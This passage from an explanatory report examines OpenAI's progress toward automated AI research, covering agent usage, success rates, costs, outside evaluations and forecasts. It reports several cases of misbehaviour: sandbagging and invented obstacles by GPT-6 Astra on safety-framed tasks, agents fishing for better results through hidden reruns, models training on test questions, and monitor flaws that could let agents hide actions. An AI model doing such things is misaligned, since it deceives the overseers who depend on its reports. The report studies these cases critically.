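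Outside reviewers also found weaknesses in the monitoring that Chen described. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had identified several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that the two groups had not verified this.

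Both pauses were short enough to fit Chen's promise to stay near the frontier. They also fit Pachocki's promise to hold back when necessary, so they don't show which promise would take priority if the two conflicted.

### How Altman's view changed

Altman's position changed considerably between July and mid-September. According to 茄子, in July he called "AI authoritarianism" the biggest current risk, warned against a small group of people or companies controlling AI, and said that trading freedom for safety had always been a net loss in the long run. Huxiu reports that in August he was worried about people losing control of AI as well as about concentrated power. He wanted to make AI safer by releasing it, reporting accidents and correcting mistakes, and was sceptical of working everything out in a laboratory first. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*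 (2026) reports that by mid-September he was saying safety must come before business pressure in determining how fast OpenAI moves.

In December he went further, saying that his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. Sanders reports that Altman, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", found this hard to accept. He probably changed his position more because of events than to suit his audience, since he expressed all but one of these views in long, friendly interviews where he had little reason to sound cautious.

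Altman's limit differs from Pachocki's, though. Altman wants governments to restrict how intelligent models can become relative to people, so that people can still understand them and make good predictions about the future. Pachocki would tie scaling to confidence in alignment and monitoring. If a lab built a model far smarter than any person and had excellent evidence that it was safe, Pachocki's standard would seem to allow the lab to continue, but Altman's would not until people had caught up. Altman expects them to catch up, so he doesn't think the limit has to last forever. He was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant to draw this line, but it is the clearest substantive difference between him and Pachocki.

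The US government has shown little interest in either kind of limit. Condon reports that Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without government action, the decision stays with the labs, and Chen's question of how far one company can fall behind the others becomes more important.

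### What people will still do

Chen answers that people with many ideas become more valuable, but that is based on what people are currently good at. It holds only until models acquire taste, which could be soon by his own argument.

Pachocki treats the role of people as something to be built deliberately. He sees the core challenge of automating AI research as getting there "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement ...". He also wants society to find an intrinsic value in being human once AI can perform most tasks, which suggests he doesn't expect people to keep their role by being better at the work.

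Together, the two views imply a problem that neither man has addressed. If models come to have better research judgement than people, the people in Pachocki's loop will be supervising work that models do better. They will also slow it down, because a person may need a day to review what a group of agents produces in an hour. A lab in a close race would have a strong incentive to review less. Shared safety standards would help by making every lab bear the same delay, and Altman's limit would help by keeping models at a level where people can still follow what they are doing.

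Altman talks more about people outside research. He expects people to be busier in a world with superintelligence, and pointed out that earlier technology never delivered the four-hour working week, according to 茄子. In December he described start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of agents, which he said was not possible at that scale a year earlier. He also expects AI to make society much richer, even if steep price drops cause measured GDP to fall.

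The historical comparison is weak evidence, because earlier machines took over some tasks but left many that only people could do. Pachocki is imagining a world where that is no longer true. The start-ups show that a few people can do far more with agents, but they offer little evidence about what work would be left for people who don't run a company.

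## What measurements and outside tests show about automated research

OpenAI has published a lot of data on how much its researchers use agents, but much less on whether agents can do the longest tasks in its definition of an automated research intern. When it declared the intern goal met in its report of 6 September 2026, it called the measurements preliminary. Outside tests published since July suggest that agents are good at the engineering side of research but much weaker at inventing methods and judging results.

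### What OpenAI measured

The best-known figure in OpenAI's report is that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious bug. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but it measures running time, not output. By October the ratio was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The ratio can get that high because researchers run several agents at once. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four.

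In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute grew significantly over the same period, which would probably have led to more experiments even without agents.

The decline in requests for help is more convincing evidence. Researchers posted fewer of them in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and the company knew of no other human-run channel where requests had risen to make up the difference. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers seem to have been getting useful answers from agents instead of colleagues.

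OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January most of the output was code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities. But planning would look small by this measure in any case, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the code for a project can take thousands of lines.

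### How often agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks set by researchers and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours work that is easy to check, the kind that reinforcement learning best trains models to do. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

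In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The table gives the results reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that some of the gain could come from researchers learning which tasks suit agents and changing what they delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

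None of these success rates covers the multi-day tasks in the intern definition, since eight hours is a single working day. In the October figures, success fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when the length of the task doubled. As a rough guess, if it kept falling at that rate, agents would complete about 20% of three-day tasks by themselves. That would satisfy OpenAI's definition, which sets no minimum success rate and lets people step in, but researchers could not rely on agents to finish such tasks alone.

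OpenAI's safety framework has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for self-improvement. Two months later, the company said it had its automated research intern. Either the intern required less capability than "High", or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing a few days before the announcement, made it possible.

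### What the agents cost

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, Chen said researchers would "soon spend as much on Codex" as OpenAI spends on hiring them, The Information reports. OpenAI's later figures allow a rough check of this claim. They are based on API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay for the same agent use. The annual amounts below assume 250 workdays.

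| Researcher, ranked by agent use | Mid-August, per day | Per year | October, per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $600 | $150,000 | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

Chen was talking about total spending, which depends on the average researcher's use, and a few heavy users raise the average above the median. In October the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day, and the next four tenths at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least 0.1 × 23,000 + 0.4 × 2,400 = $3,260 a day, or about $815,000 a year. The same calculation for August gives about $235,000. Pay at leading AI labs varies widely, but $815,000 is high enough that Chen's prediction had probably come true, or nearly so, within about three months.

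List prices overstate what OpenAI spends, because it does not pay its own profit margin. They still partly reflect the real cost, since a chip that runs a researcher's agent can't serve a paying customer at the same time. The median rose fourfold between mid-August and October, which fits the rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, but OpenAI said that part of the recent increase may come from a shift to more expensive models.

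Spending on this scale shows that OpenAI values agents highly, but not how much they speed up research. The November report's survey of 101 people offers a crude estimate. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier agents. If six people with agents are as good as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for compute gives about 1.4 times. The question was hypothetical, but both numbers are far below the 5.7 agent-workdays of running time.

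### Bottlenecks

A large speed-up in part of the work can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents do 60% of the work ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so it is about 2.2 times faster. If agents did that 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of only 2.5 times.

The slow 40% might include choosing ideas, waiting for long training runs and competing for chips. It also includes Chen and Pachocki's ranking of about 300 projects. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

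The most direct outside estimate of the overall effect is for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for capabilities as a whole and reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. However, METR's estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

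Anthropic's own figures are somewhat at odds with that explanation. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. Even if that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For AI to explain most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it would also have to speed up much of the work that people lead, which is plausible but harder to measure.

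### Whether agents can invent new methods

Chen has said that models are "better at invention than we think". Epoch AI tested a similar claim by asking agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the human method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results without help.

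OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. The method from Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. Because scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs of a useless method will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean if the scores follow a bell curve. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Delegating the work saves much less time if a person has to check every result carefully enough to catch this.

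Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. This matters for OpenAI's September claim because rebuilding a published method is much closer to an intern's job than inventing one, although these agents worked without the human direction an intern would have had.

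The comparison is also harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already worked, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched the paper either, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a person. The result also covers only one problem.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents two questions from unpublished human research and asked the researchers who had done that work to assess the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways when the team repeated the test. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes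 it harder to explain away a surprising result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly.

Other tests showed a similar lack of originality. In one that researchers presented in Seoul, models including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had to improve four open-source models in areas such as mathematics and medicine. They made significant improvements but did not do quite as well as people would, and they tended to use conventional methods. Some cheated by training on the test questions. Ben Rank, one of the researchers, expected AI to match people at this work by December. In a separate test of research agents by the AI company Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

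These tests mostly used models that OpenAI has since surpassed. Staff interviewed for OpenAI's November report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", though one researcher had "no confidence" that their edge over the agents in ideas would last. These interviews are the best evidence so far for Chen's view that models will supply more of the innovations, but they come from OpenAI's own staff and do not show how much of the work Codex did.

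### The record in pretraining

Most of these figures describe what goes into research. A better test is whether the resulting models improve faster. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of its models' pretraining loss, or prediction error, on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

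This result is striking because the scaling laws Chen relies on would suggest a slowdown. Methods or data must have improved, or compute must have grown much faster.

The record does not show how much of the change came from AI. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the largest effect it described was still to come. A sevenfold change in the loss also does not mean that research is going seven times faster, since a single very good idea can lower the loss a lot.

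### Automating safety research

One of OpenAI's main arguments for building an automated researcher is that it could also work on alignment. A finding the company published in November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), is a serious problem for this argument. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

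OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors in order to improve them, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. But researchers can work around an open refusal, while if the model does poor work and hides it, they may abandon a good idea because it seems to have failed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

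If later models behave the same way, automation will speed up capabilities research more than the safety research that is supposed to keep pace with it. OpenAI could compensate by putting more people on safety, and to some extent it has. EconoTimes reports that its measure of staff effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked.

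### Outside forecasts for 2028

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects faster progress than OpenAI's target implies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The slowdown condition matters because both Altman and Pachocki now want limits on AI development.

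The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published as Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Both forecasts describe a more capable system than OpenAI's March 2028 goal requires. Under that goal, people still supervise the system, and it doesn't have to be better than the best researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right, OpenAI should meet the goal early unless development slows. OpenAI could still meet it if Erdil is right, with a system that runs whole projects while people choose the questions and catch the mistakes.
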